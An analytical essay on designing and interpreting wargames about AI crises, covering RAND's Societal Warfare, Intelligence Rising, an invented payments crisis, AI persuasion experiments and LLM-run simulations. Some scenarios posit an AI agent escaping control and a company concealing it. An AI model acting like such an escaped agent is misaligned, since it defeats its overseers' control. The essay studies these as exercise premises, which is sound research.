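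Designers can recruit people to play the public instead of modelling it. In this format, called a jury game, a large group of participants plays the audience, and their reactions decide what works. Canada's defence research agency ran a series of these games for a NATO working group in 2021. Up to 50 people played residents of a fictional country, talked to one another on a closed social network and answered regular polls. Participants can react in ways the designers didn't build into the game, such as ignoring a message or turning it into a joke. But they have agreed to spend the day reading messages, which most of a real public would never do, and they have to guess how a resident of an invented country would feel. Organisers can reduce the guesswork by recruiting people with relevant backgrounds. For one game, the US Centre for Advanced Red Teaming found 223 participants who had grown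 up in one of the countries whose people the game was about.

A smaller game can include one or two citizens and a journalist. If the person playing the journalist decides whether to report a rumour, the designers don't need a rule for how far it spreads. One person's judgement then stands in for every newsroom in the country, so changing the player between runs is worthwhile.

The last option is to have an umpire judge the outcome. In a matrix game that RAND developed for the US Marine Corps, judges score the difficulty of an action meant to influence an audience, the quality of the planning and the strength of each side's arguments, and these scores set the number the acting team has to roll. This suits an exercise that trains information specialists, because it rewards good planning. In an exploratory game, however, it would build in the assumption that well-planned messages persuade more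 people.

Other published influence games are also for teaching. The British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, helped to produce "Defending Defender" to teach the principles of strategic communications. Two to eight players represent Britain and Russia for about 45 minutes. Around 1,500 people on training courses tried the prototype. For exploration, designers are better off using two of these methods together, as the ministry recommends, and investigating why the results disagree, for example when the judges expect a message to succeed but the jury is unmoved.

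### RAND's Societal Warfare games

In RAND's Societal Warfare scenario, Americans are angry about AI and worried about its safety and about losing their jobs to it. China runs a coordinated information campaign that exploits these grievances, and the campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran the scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, using its two-hour Day After format. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, all acting as members of the Principals Committee.

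The players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. The scenario deliberately mixed protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack, so the slow attribution is partly a result of the design. The recommendation to clarify who has the authority to act against such a campaign is more informative. A protest has legal protection that an attack on a data centre does not, and different agencies deal with each. Lawyers can check whether anyone is allowed to act while it is still unclear which is happening.

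The players also concluded that state and local officials might face a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. This is plausible, since county police are likely to reach a burning data centre before federal officials do. But every player had a federal role, so this is a federal view of what the states lack. A version with a governor and a local police chief could show what those officials would ask for and how long they would wait before acting alone. Researchers could also ask officials in a few states whom they would call.

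The players also concluded that diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak against such a fast campaign, but they had little chance to test this. The UK Ministry of Defence estimates that players generally need five or six turns to explore how the effects of influence spread, and the Day After format has two. The players could judge that a response looked inadequate, but they couldn't see how the public might react to it because nobody played the public.

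The same gap matters most for the conclusion about trust. According to Arnold and colleagues, players found that hostile narratives succeeded because their targets already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the narratives were convincing. But the scenario assumed both the initial distrust and the campaign's success, since the campaign had to cause enough unrest for the crisis to escalate. To separate the two explanations, players would have needed some runs with a trusting public and others with a clumsier campaign.

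The players may still have been right. Some had worked in government and may have known of real campaigns that succeeded this way. If so, their conclusion would rest on those cases, which analysts could examine directly.

### Two rules for who believes a message

If the designers added a public to the scenario, they would still need a rule for who believes what. Suppose a hostile message reaches 100 people, 30 of whom distrust the government and AI companies. Under rule A, the message converts 10 per cent of everyone, or 10 people. Under rule B, it converts 30 per cent of the distrustful and 1 per cent of the rest, which is 9 plus 0.7, or 9.7 people. The quality of the message makes no difference under rule B, which assumes that distrustful people will accept almost anything that fits what they already think.

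About ten people change their minds under either rule, so players who see only one run cannot tell which rule the white cell is using. The two rules give different results when the designers change the message or the public.

| Change | Converts under rule A | Converts under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.7 |
| Message half as good | 5 | 9.7 |
| Distrustful group cut from 30 to 15 | 10 | 5.35 |
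| Both changes | 5 | 5.35 |

Under rule A, a government gains by making hostile messages less effective but not by winning back trust, and under rule B the reverse is true. RAND recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, through retraining for workers, AI literacy and credible safety commitments from AI firms. That is good advice if the public behaves as in rule B. If it behaves as in rule A, these measures will not protect against an influence campaign, though they may be worth having for other reasons. Players of either version could come away confident in a policy lesson that follows from the rule the designers chose.

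If a team improved the government's position in both ways, as in the bottom row, the number of converts would fall by about half under either rule. The team could then credit whichever measure it already favoured.

Rule B also assumes both that distrustful people are easier to convert and that the quality of the message makes no difference. The first may be true without the second, since a poor message may convert fewer distrustful people than a good one. If halving the quality of the message also halved both of rule B's rates, to 15 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the message would convert 4.85 people. Halving the distrustful group instead would leave 5.35 converts, so the two policies would work almost equally well. The players' conclusion in Societal Warfare treats distrust and persuasiveness as rival explanations, but a campaign's success could depend on both.

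Even if distrust is what matters, a government can't halve it during a three-week crisis. Players who accept rule B still have to decide what to do during the crisis, and the designers should record that decision separately from the players' advice about the years before it.

Outside the game, researchers could tell the rules apart by finding out how many of the people who changed their minds were already distrustful. Under rule A, 3 of the 10 converts would have been distrustful before the campaign, compared with 9 of the 9.7 under rule B. The researchers would have to question the same people before and after the campaign, because asking about trust only afterwards could lead them to mistake distrust the campaign created for distrust it exploited.

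### What persuasion experiments can supply

Some evidence of this kind exists for single conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which, and rated the position again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Relative to that group, persuaders chosen at random from the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13.

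A random draw decided which kind of persuader each participant met, so these differences are evidence that the persuader matters. This counts against the part of rule B in which quality changes nothing. Even among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. However, a person can oppose a policy and still trust the government, so these results cannot justify the figures of 30 and 1 per cent in rule B.

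Designers cannot copy the 13 points into rule A either. The figure is a change in average agreement, which could come from many people moving slightly, so it does not mean that 13 people in 100 changed sides. It also comes from a particular kind of conversation. When the researchers made the AI write at the length and speed of a human, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Designers therefore have no basis for using the larger effect in a scenario where AI only writes short posts.

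A campaign's effect also depends on how many people it reaches. If 2 per cent of a country's adults had such a conversation and each moved by 12.9 points, average agreement would rise by about a quarter of a point. If 20 per cent did, it would rise by 2.6 points. The experiments don't show which share is realistic, because the researchers recruited and paid their participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness, so it can matter more when the aim is to persuade a whole population. They add that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, while much persuasion happens between people who know each other.

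The effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For a game set ten months after a campaign, 1.9 points is a reasonable starting figure.

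Most crisis games cover days or weeks, but two measurements do not show how the AI's effect changed between them. After one month, the effect would still be about 10.7 points if it shrank by the same proportion every month for ten months, but it could be close to 2 points if most of it vanished in the first week. A designer whose game covers a month has to choose one of these assumptions, or run the game with each and see whether any team's decision changes. Nobody yet knows whether several conversations would sustain the effect or build on it.

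The gap between opinion and action is even larger. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence relative to the comparison group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable when participants received another £1 to divide. Giving away a few pence is real behaviour, but it is weak evidence of who would attack a data centre. A game like Societal Warfare needs separate tracks for what people believe and what they are prepared to do, with a stated reason whenever a change in belief changes what they are prepared to do.

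The experiments also suggest a decision that designers could give to a player. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build persuasive AI can decide which positions their models will argue for. In the payments crisis, the government might ask the AI company to stop its models from arguing that people should withdraw their savings. But the company is under suspicion, and if its models refused to discuss the subject, the crowd outside its offices would probably take that as proof of a cover-up. The company's player can decide whether to agree, and what to ask for in return, without any rule about conversion rates.

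## How is a crisis among several states, companies and AI systems turned into a game?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, all 50 players advised the same president. When they predicted that China would refuse to cooperate during an American mobilisation, no player could respond as China. Designers who want responses from China, or from the company whose AI is at fault, have to give each its own team, with a separate briefing and separate moves.

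### What separate teams add

Suppose that in the payments crisis the AI company finds a gap in its logs and cannot account for a second agent. A single advisory group would either read this in its shared briefing or never hear of it. If the company has its own team, that team can tell the ministry, tell only its lawyers, or falsely announce that it has accounted for every agent. The foreign government's team can offer its server logs only if the ministry publicly clears it first, and the ministry can insist on seeing the logs before doing so. The designers then learn what the ministry might have to concede to get the logs, which an advisory group could only guess.

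Simultaneous moves can also have effects that nobody wanted. In one round, the ministry cuts the settlement system off from the internet while the company sends the banks a removal tool over the internet. Each move is sensible on its own, but the disconnection stops the tool from arriving. The foreign government sees only the disconnection, takes it for preparation for a counterattack, and stops sharing information. If the teams had moved one after another, the company would have seen the disconnection and sent an engineer with a disk.

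Some evidence suggests that predictions improve when players interact. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports that the forecasting researchers Green, Graefe and Armstrong asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's place. Groups who took the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to the actual decisions. The researchers could check these predictions against real outcomes, which isn't possible for a crisis without precedent.

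Separate teams take more people and time, so designers need a reason to use them. Avin and colleagues cite three conditions from E. A. Parson under which role play is suitable: the outcome depends on how several actors' decisions interact, nobody knows the full range of options, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The payments crisis meets all three. It would not if the designers only wanted to know how a central bank should restore its records, and a few engineers could then answer the question without separate teams.

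### How Intelligence Rising works

In the early free-form games of Intelligence Rising, players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, and a facilitator decided what happened next. The stories varied so much that Avin and colleagues had difficulty identifying patterns in them.

The first structured version of the game had eight players in four organisations: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Two people with different jobs in one organisation can disagree, and some stable alliances formed across organisations, for instance between the heads of rival laboratories. Players could not show these disagreements and alliances if each organisation had to act as one.

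Most later games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two for governments and two for companies. A turn represents about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without knowing the others'. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe two kinds of move:

- A team takes two policy actions, which can be anything it can describe, such as proposing a treaty or blockading a port. The limit makes attention scarce. An American government that spends one action on winning the next election has one left for everything else.
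- It also divides its research capacity among basic research, products and safety. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it assigned to a project.

A team can keep either kind of move secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, using dice, each team's budget, and its scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power.

Research moves teams along two lanes of technology, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has four levels, and the highest opens the way to radically transformative AI, which the designers define as AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Along the way, new products create "concerns", such as mass unemployment, and global stability falls if nobody deals with them. In one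 example, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions everyone loses. A team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls to find out whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to prevent a good ending. If each system had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80 per cent with one deployment, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. The risk therefore rises with the number of deployments, even when every team is as careful as a lone developer would be. Rolling separately also treats the systems as independent. If one team had stolen its model from another, the two copies would probably have the same flaws, and a single roll would be more realistic.

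### What happened in 43 games

The facilitators' study covers games only up to July 2024. In those games, the Chinese government and Chinese company teams tended to sit at one table and plan as a single actor, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. The American government team spent its early turns trying to win over American companies, which deceived it far more often than Chinese companies deceived their government.

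Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. The victims often found out near the end of the game, when they could no longer do much about it. By then one bloc frequently led in research and the other in cyber power, so the bloc that was behind in research could use theft to take the lead. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their defences against theft, but these could still fail on an unlucky dice roll.

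Players agreed to slow development or pursue it jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party broke the agreement. Teams that began negotiating near the end rarely found terms both sides would accept. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. The best endings came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification.

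In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the choice to wait. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to wait, although many players knew the field of AI safety and had spent the game telling others how important safety was.

### Which findings came from the rules?

| Finding | What the rules or facilitators supplied | What was left to the players |
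|---|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act early | Which problems governments worked on, often those of the previous generation of AI |
| Theft is common and can decide the game | Cyber power scores, secret moves and research worth stealing | Whether to steal, and how much to spend on defence |
| Agreements break down | A secret question to each party about whether it will comply | When to start negotiating, and whether to comply |
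| Chinese teams act as one | A Chinese company beside a Chinese government, and easier nationalisation than in the United States | Sitting and planning together |
| The runner-up attacks | Victory conditions and a decisive technology | Whether an attack was worth the risk |
| Nobody delays deployment | Victory conditions, a final turn and an explicit offer to wait | Refusing the offer |

The top row shows the clearest example of a result built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. Players also arrived expecting competition. *Intelligence Rising*, the page about the game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, describes AI development as a "highly competitive environment". The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, present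 the game's dynamics as representative of the future of AI.

The refusal to delay is harder to classify. The rules allowed waiting and the facilitator suggested it, but the scoring may have made it a poor choice. Suppose a team believes that its system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe now and a 90 per cent chance if it waits one turn. A rival whose system is also 70 per cent safe may deploy in the meantime, with probability *q*. The team scores 1 if it deploys a safe system, 0 if anyone deploys an unsafe one, and *v* if the rival deploys a safe one first. The team's expected score is 0.7 if it deploys now and 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.7*vq* if it waits.

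If a safe victory for the rival is worth nothing, waiting is better only when *q* is below 22 per cent. If it is worth 0.8, because everyone survives, waiting is better when *q* is below 59 per cent. If the game ends this turn, a team that waits scores nothing, so it will deploy regardless of what it thinks about safety. This last case matters because more than one team often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe their game as implicitly zero-sum.

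Game theory can show how much of a game's outcome follows from such scores alone, before anyone plays. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) works out the most likely actions in mathematical models of a race between states. Adding cumulative risks to the model, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. Designers could do a similar calculation with their own victory conditions before the first run, because a game in which every player deploys adds little if the calculation already predicted that result.

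In some games the players did wait, pausing development before they reached AGI, and these games often ended better. Holding back a finished system may be much harder than stopping before anyone has one, which would be a useful finding if it held under different rules. To test this, the designers could roll a die after each late turn to decide whether the game continues, so that no team knows which turn is the last, and give teams partial credit for a rival's safe success. If teams still refused to wait, their refusal would be harder to attribute to the scoring.

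Agreements can also break often even when every player is fairly honest. If four parties each comply 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four comply only 41 per cent of the time. Each party must comply more than 84 per cent of the time before full compliance is more likely than at least one defection. Secretly asking every party whether it wants to defect may also suggest the idea to them. A stricter test would leave out the question and require a team to use one of its two policy actions to cheat.

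One insight about agreements probably came more from the players. States that were losing the race feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on them, and this fear drove some of the late attacks. The facilitators came to think that a successful agreement often has to guarantee the loser's autonomy as well as limit the technology. This conclusion depends on the game's premise that radically transformative AI gives its owner a decisive advantage. If that premise holds, diplomats can check whether actual proposals lack such a guarantee.

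### Who played, and who was watching

The Chinese teams acted as one although no rule required it, but this does not show how China would act in a real crisis. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 elsewhere (mostly in continental Europe) and 8 online. None of the in-person games was in China. The players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many found Western roles more comfortable. The facilitators add that a confident portrayal is not necessarily accurate. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

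The bloc is therefore best read as evidence of how Western players interested in AI imagine Chinese politics, and the same applies to the observation that China's team took safety at least as seriously as the American team. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that, over years of facilitating, they became more accepting of China "winning" a race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy, but the responsible China they had watched was largely the creation of Western players.

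The players also had similar backgrounds. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members are generally very interested in AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in or were training for AI development or governance. The facilitators argue that this expertise made the play more realistic. It probably did for questions about how laboratories compete for researchers, but AI experts may not know how a Chinese ministry treats a Chinese company.

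The three facilitators had also designed the game, ruled on its open-ended moves and written up the results. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They filled in documentation forms for only 17 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not run any of the games, led the discussions in which the facilitators chose their questions and sorted their observations. Each facilitator had listed observations alone before the sorting, which helps, but the three had been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

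They also argue that a game with four teams can still produce a plausible story because a few governments and companies hold most of the power over AI. In the early free-form games, teams without advanced research or authority over it had few options and rarely changed the outcome. But the facilitators decided what those teams could achieve, so this result partly reflects the facilitators' view of who matters. They concede that their game neglects start-ups, which were leading much of the real innovation.

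They also defend the pace of AI progress in the game. They deliberately made it faster than their own median forecasts, then found that the game's technology approximated events up to 2024 surprisingly well. This is some evidence for the technology levels, but it does not test the treaties, thefts and attacks, for which there were no comparable events.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on newer research into AI regulation, and they left games with that feature out of the study. A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game in 2024. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), company teams could by then represent OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a full game took four to five hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios that races in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. The game has an American election every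 second turn, so players cannot avoid this disruption, but they choose what a new president does.

The study recommended narrower games about particular problems, and the charity has since made one, Science 2030, a role-playing game about the next five years of AI in science. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announced that the charity's staff would introduce it at a June 2026 session with Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

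### Choosing which relationships to play

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how developing and deploying AGI affects relations between states. National leaders have to bring AGI into their own societies while facing economic, military and cultural challenges. Intelligence Rising builds towards deployment, with much of the tension between a government and its companies, while Tsunami also covers how deployment affects the countries involved.

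The best focus depends on the question. Designers who want to know whether a company would admit that an agent had escaped need a company team that can lie to its government. Designers who want to know how neighbours would react to a country that has put AGI in charge of its ports could let the white cell speak for the company and use the extra players to represent more governments. RAND separates Tsunami's lessons about how nations might behave from its lessons about game design, which is a sensible precaution because a game's design can easily produce the behaviour seen in it.

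A much smaller exercise more closely resembled the payments crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a workshop held in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. The scenario opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and then the possibility that China had achieved AGI. Participants played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. They had to verify the intelligence, contain the incident and choose a proportionate response, although their roles had different priorities.

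The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. But the organisers had built both into the scenario, and had presented their own research on AI risks before play began. Peter Huang, a participant, said there was no plan or manual for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. Researchers can check whether such plans exist by asking the agencies. Huang's doubt is more useful as an exploratory result, because it suggests preparing the connections between agencies instead of a script for each threat. To find out which connections to prepare, the organisers would need to record which role held a fact that another was waiting for and how long it took to pass it on.

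### A recipe for a multi-actor incident

Asking who could delay someone else's response is a better way to start choosing teams than listing important organisations. An actor needs its own team if it has a fact or a power that others need and a reason to withhold it. The police in the payments crisis have vital knowledge but little reason to hide it from the ministry, so they can share the government's team. The white cell can run the intruding program, which leaves four teams, unless the program's motives are part of what the game is studying.

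| Team | What only this team knows at the start | Link to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Home government and central bank | The country can go four days without payments before food deliveries stop | Whether it reveals its deadline to get help, though the deadline weakens its bargaining position |
| AI company | A second agent has been missing since Friday | How soon it tells the government, and what protection it asks for first |
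| Foreign government | One of its intelligence units had access to the banks' software supplier last year | Whether it shares server logs that might expose the unit |
| Foreign hosting firm | One customer's machines are behaving oddly, and the contract forbids inspection | Who can make it switch them off, and how quickly |

All four facts could be true whoever caused the crisis. The missing agent may be harmless, the intelligence unit may never have used its access, and the odd customer may be a badly written video service. Each team can therefore hold a real secret while the culprit stays undecided. If a briefing told the foreign government's player that the government was innocent, the player would act with a confidence that real officials might not have, because officials who suspect their own intelligence service must decide whether to ask it.

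Four teams are enough for most purposes, and adding more makes the game harder to follow. Four teams form 6 pairs and eight form 28, and someone has to follow what passes between them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the overall story hard to track in online games with many parallel video chats and private messages. If an organisation is likely to be divided, putting two roles in one team is easier than adding another team. For example, the AI company could have a chief executive who wants to protect the firm and a head of security who wants to warn the banks.

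Each round needs time for private negotiation before the teams submit their moves simultaneously. Teams write offers and promises on numbered slips and pass them through the white cell, which records the time but does not change them. After the game, the designers can compare what each team promised with what it did, without relying on a facilitator's memory. Each team also writes down why it expects its move to work and which other team it is depending on. In the round with the removal tool, the company would have written that it was depending on the banks being online, and the designers could have traced the failure to a missing message between the company and the ministry.

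If the teams have victory conditions, each should gain something when the crisis ends well under another team's leadership. The last round should come without warning. Otherwise teams may break their promises at the end simply because nobody will have time to punish them.

In the debrief, the organisers ask each team what it would have done differently if it had known each of the other teams' secrets. When a secret would have changed a team's decisions, the designers can change one link and run the game again with new players. For example, they could require the company to report a missing agent within an hour. If the ministry still waits until the evening to disconnect the banks, late reporting probably didn't cause the delay, and the next run can test whether the ministry was waiting for the foreign government's logs.

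## How is structure drawn from play, and can more runs replace missing history?

One day of the payments game with four separate teams might leave the designers with 200 numbered slips, a file of written moves, a list of rulings and a recording of the debrief. Everyone in the room also leaves with a story about the day, usually built around its most dramatic hour. Analysts can check that story by going through the records one decision at a time.

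### From notes to a map

Coding means sorting notes under fixed labels so that analysts can compare runs. For each decision, they record what the team chose, why, and what it was waiting for. They also record where the reason came from, because a reason the designers wrote into a briefing is not a discovery. Four entries from an imagined run might look like this.

| Time | Choice | Reason the team wrote down | Waiting for | Origin of the reason |
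|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 11:00 | AI company does not report its missing agent | Its lawyers fear blame for the whole crisis | A promise of legal protection | Player |
| Day 1, 14:00 | Ministry keeps the banks online | Wages are due tomorrow | The company's word on whether the program is still running | Briefing |
| Day 2, 09:00 | Hosting firm refuses to inspect a customer's machines | The contract forbids it | A court order | Briefing |
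| Day 2, 16:00 | Foreign government withholds its server logs | The ministry hinted on television that it was guilty | A public retraction | Player |

Analysts need to know players' reasons as well as their choices. Suppose that in two runs the ministry keeps the banks online until evening, in one because it is waiting for the company to report and in the other because it fears a panic. An analyst who counted only choices would record the same event twice, but a law that made companies report faster would help only the ministry that was waiting. Reasons written down before a move are better evidence than reasons given in the debrief, because by then players know how things turned out.

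Two people should code the same notes separately. Suppose each marks 30 of 50 decisions as "blocked by another team", and they agree on 40 of the 50, or 80 per cent. If they had each applied the label at random at the same rate, they would be expected to agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coders should then discuss the ten disputed decisions, since the label may be vague.

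Next, the analysts draw a causal loop diagram, a tool from system dynamics (the study of feedback), with arrows from cause to effect. A plus sign means that the two things rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls as the other rises. In the imagined run, public suspicion of the AI company makes its lawyers more afraid (+), their fear keeps the company silent for longer (+), and when the news leaks, the long silence increases suspicion (+). These arrows form a loop in which suspicion leads to more suspicion. In another loop, which eases the crisis, mounting unpaid wages make the ministry more willing to reveal its deadline (+), this makes the hosting firm act sooner (+), and the earlier action reduces unpaid wages (−). A loop with an odd number of minus signs dampens change, and one with an even number, or none, amplifies it.

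If analysts label each arrow with the source of its evidence, they can remove the arrows that came from a briefing or a ruling and see what remains. The suspicion loop closes only if the news leaks, so if the white cell leaked it in an inject, the designers closed the loop themselves. The arrows from suspicion to fear and from fear to silence may still be worth reporting, because they came from the players.

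### A map of a game that ran once

Many security games run only once and may have few observers. In *Blind Modeling the Peace Game*, Clancy, Gawrys and colleagues (2024) tested whether outsiders could recover a game's structure from a single playing. In the Peace Game, 30 participants spend two days as the staff of an American embassy in Ikhaya, a fictional country resembling several African ones, and deal with a series of complications. Retired senior officers on the control team represent Washington, decide when to release each new plot line, and agree among themselves what the players' actions achieve.

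A system scientist, a geographer acting as an ethnographer, and two interns observed the game. None of them had played it or trained for it. They took timestamped notes and charted who interacted with whom. The system scientist tracked nine "behaviour modes", qualities of play that rise and fall over time, such as teamwork, energy, stress and progress towards the team's goals. Another mode was how the players seemed to see their situation, on a scale from simple (0 to 1) through complicated (1 to 2) to complex (2 to 3).

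Early on the first day, teamwork, energy and stress rose, and players came to see the situation as complex. Near the end of the day they tired and lost some of that understanding. The researchers then built a causal loop diagram to explain the nine modes. In the part they describe, players learn how many parts the situation has through awareness of events, and how those parts affect one another through experience of embassy work, but fatigue weakens both.

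Clancy and colleagues treat the diagram as a hypothesis about what produced the behaviour. They do not report testing it on a second game, and many different diagrams could reproduce nine curves from one game. The control team also set the pace of new plot lines, so the stress curve may partly reflect the organisers' timetable.

The loops they describe are about the players, not Ikhaya, so analysts of the payments crisis would need to track other things, such as how many banks are online and how many requests are waiting for an answer. Fatigue still matters as a rival explanation. If teams in an all-day game cannot agree on a treaty in the last hour, they may be tired as well as mistrustful. Designers could hold the same negotiation in the morning in some runs and see whether it goes better.

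A team can also start with a causal diagram. Ellis's *Paramilitary Demobilization in Colombia* describes a seminar game that used a system dynamics model to represent how the parties to a peace process affected one another, and software to trace causes during play. Players can then dispute a particular link. But the modellers chose the links, so the analysts learn most when a player asks for a missing one.

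### Counterexamples and paired runs

A map will fit the runs that analysts drew it from, so they have to look for runs that contradict it. Suppose that in five of eight runs, the AI company hid its missing agent because it feared blame. In one of the other three, the company had no promise of legal protection but reported the agent within an hour, because its head of security overruled the lawyers. In another, it had the promise and still kept quiet, because it was sure the agent was harmless. The analysts would then narrow their claim to something like "fear of blame delays a report when lawyers control the decision, and legal protection may not be enough to end the delay." They can test it by writing down what they expect in the next four runs before they read the notes.

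Counterexamples also suggest what to change. The designers might play six runs in which the law protects companies that report early and six in which it does not. Suppose the company reports on the first day in five of the six protected runs and two of the six others. If protection made no difference, randomly shuffling the seven early reports among the twelve runs would still produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about one time in eight.

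Detecting a difference between two versions of a wargame can take hundreds of runs. In *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023) compare 210 games of the nuclear wargame SIGNAL in which both sides had only high-yield nuclear weapons with 216 in which both also had weapons with tailored effects. They report a slight trend but no statistically significant difference in nuclear use, citing Reddie and Goldblum's own analysis of SIGNAL. If players used nuclear weapons in about half of the games, chance alone could produce a gap of nine or ten percentage points between sets of this size, so a smaller real effect could go unnoticed even in 426 games.

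Reinhardt and colleagues also coded each round by the combination of actions that players took, then estimated how often one kind of round followed another. From these estimates, they identified the most likely route to nuclear use. They call these results preliminary and warn that coding whole rounds can hide who retaliated against whom. Analysts of an AI crisis game could use the same technique to see how often a round of silence from the company is followed by a premature accusation from the ministry. But few teams can gather enough players to run an open-ended scenario even a dozen times.

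### What repetition can establish

A small series of runs is better at showing that something can happen than at measuring how often it does. If a path appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of runs in which the path appears | Seen at least once in 4 runs | In 10 runs | In 43 runs | In 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
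| 20% | 59% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 89% | over 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 35% | 95% |

RAND played the Robot Insurgency four times. If one group in five takes a particular path, four runs would miss it about 40 per cent of the time.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of events that never occurred in play. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team held back a finished system because of safety concerns. If each game offered an independent chance to do so, a true rate of 6.7 per cent would produce no cases in 43 games with a probability of 0.933⁴³, or about one in twenty. Analysts could then say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate in that game is below about 7 per cent. Counting only the 17 games with documentation forms would raise the limit to 16 per cent.

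Runs are seldom independent. Suppose a certain path never develops with half of all facilitators and appears in 40 per cent of runs with the other half, for an average of 20 per cent. Ten runs, each with a new facilitator, have an 89 per cent chance of showing the path at least once. If one facilitator leads all ten, the chance is only 50 per cent, and a thousand more runs with that person would not raise it. Players who have all read the same forecasts can have a similar effect.

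Every run also shares the game's rules. If the scoring makes waiting a losing move, 43 games without a delay count as little more than one observation, because they all reflect the same scoring. New players and facilitators would not solve this, though new rules might.

Even a perfect estimate of how often players take a path would apply only to the game. The chance that the path occurs in the world is the chance that such a crisis begins, multiplied by the chance that the real officials and companies would then take that path. More runs of the game don't measure either chance. Past crises would be valuable because nobody designed them. In a real crisis, whether copies of the program survived a disconnection would not depend on what an umpire believed. In the game, the umpire decides whether they survive, and applies the same belief in each new run.

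### Can language models supply the runs?

Language models could at least make it easier to run many games. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* introduces Snow Globe, software in which one model moderates and others play. Each player model can receive a persona, which is a written description of its outlook, and the history of the game so far. It then says in its own words what it would do. The moderator combines the players' plans into a story of what happens next, and is also instructed to "Include unexpected consequences."

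The designers tried Snow Globe on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents. The software finished in less than a minute, while a small group of people takes twenty minutes or more. But a single model stood in for the whole group, so there was nobody to disagree with it, and disagreement is a large part of an exploratory game's purpose.

They also ran a crisis between two invented countries 20 times in each of three versions. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run when both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, in 4 when one leader was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. The hawks' personas allowed them to start a war, so the design determined the direction of this result, but it does show that the models responded to their personas. The designers caution against relying heavily on the raw probabilities.

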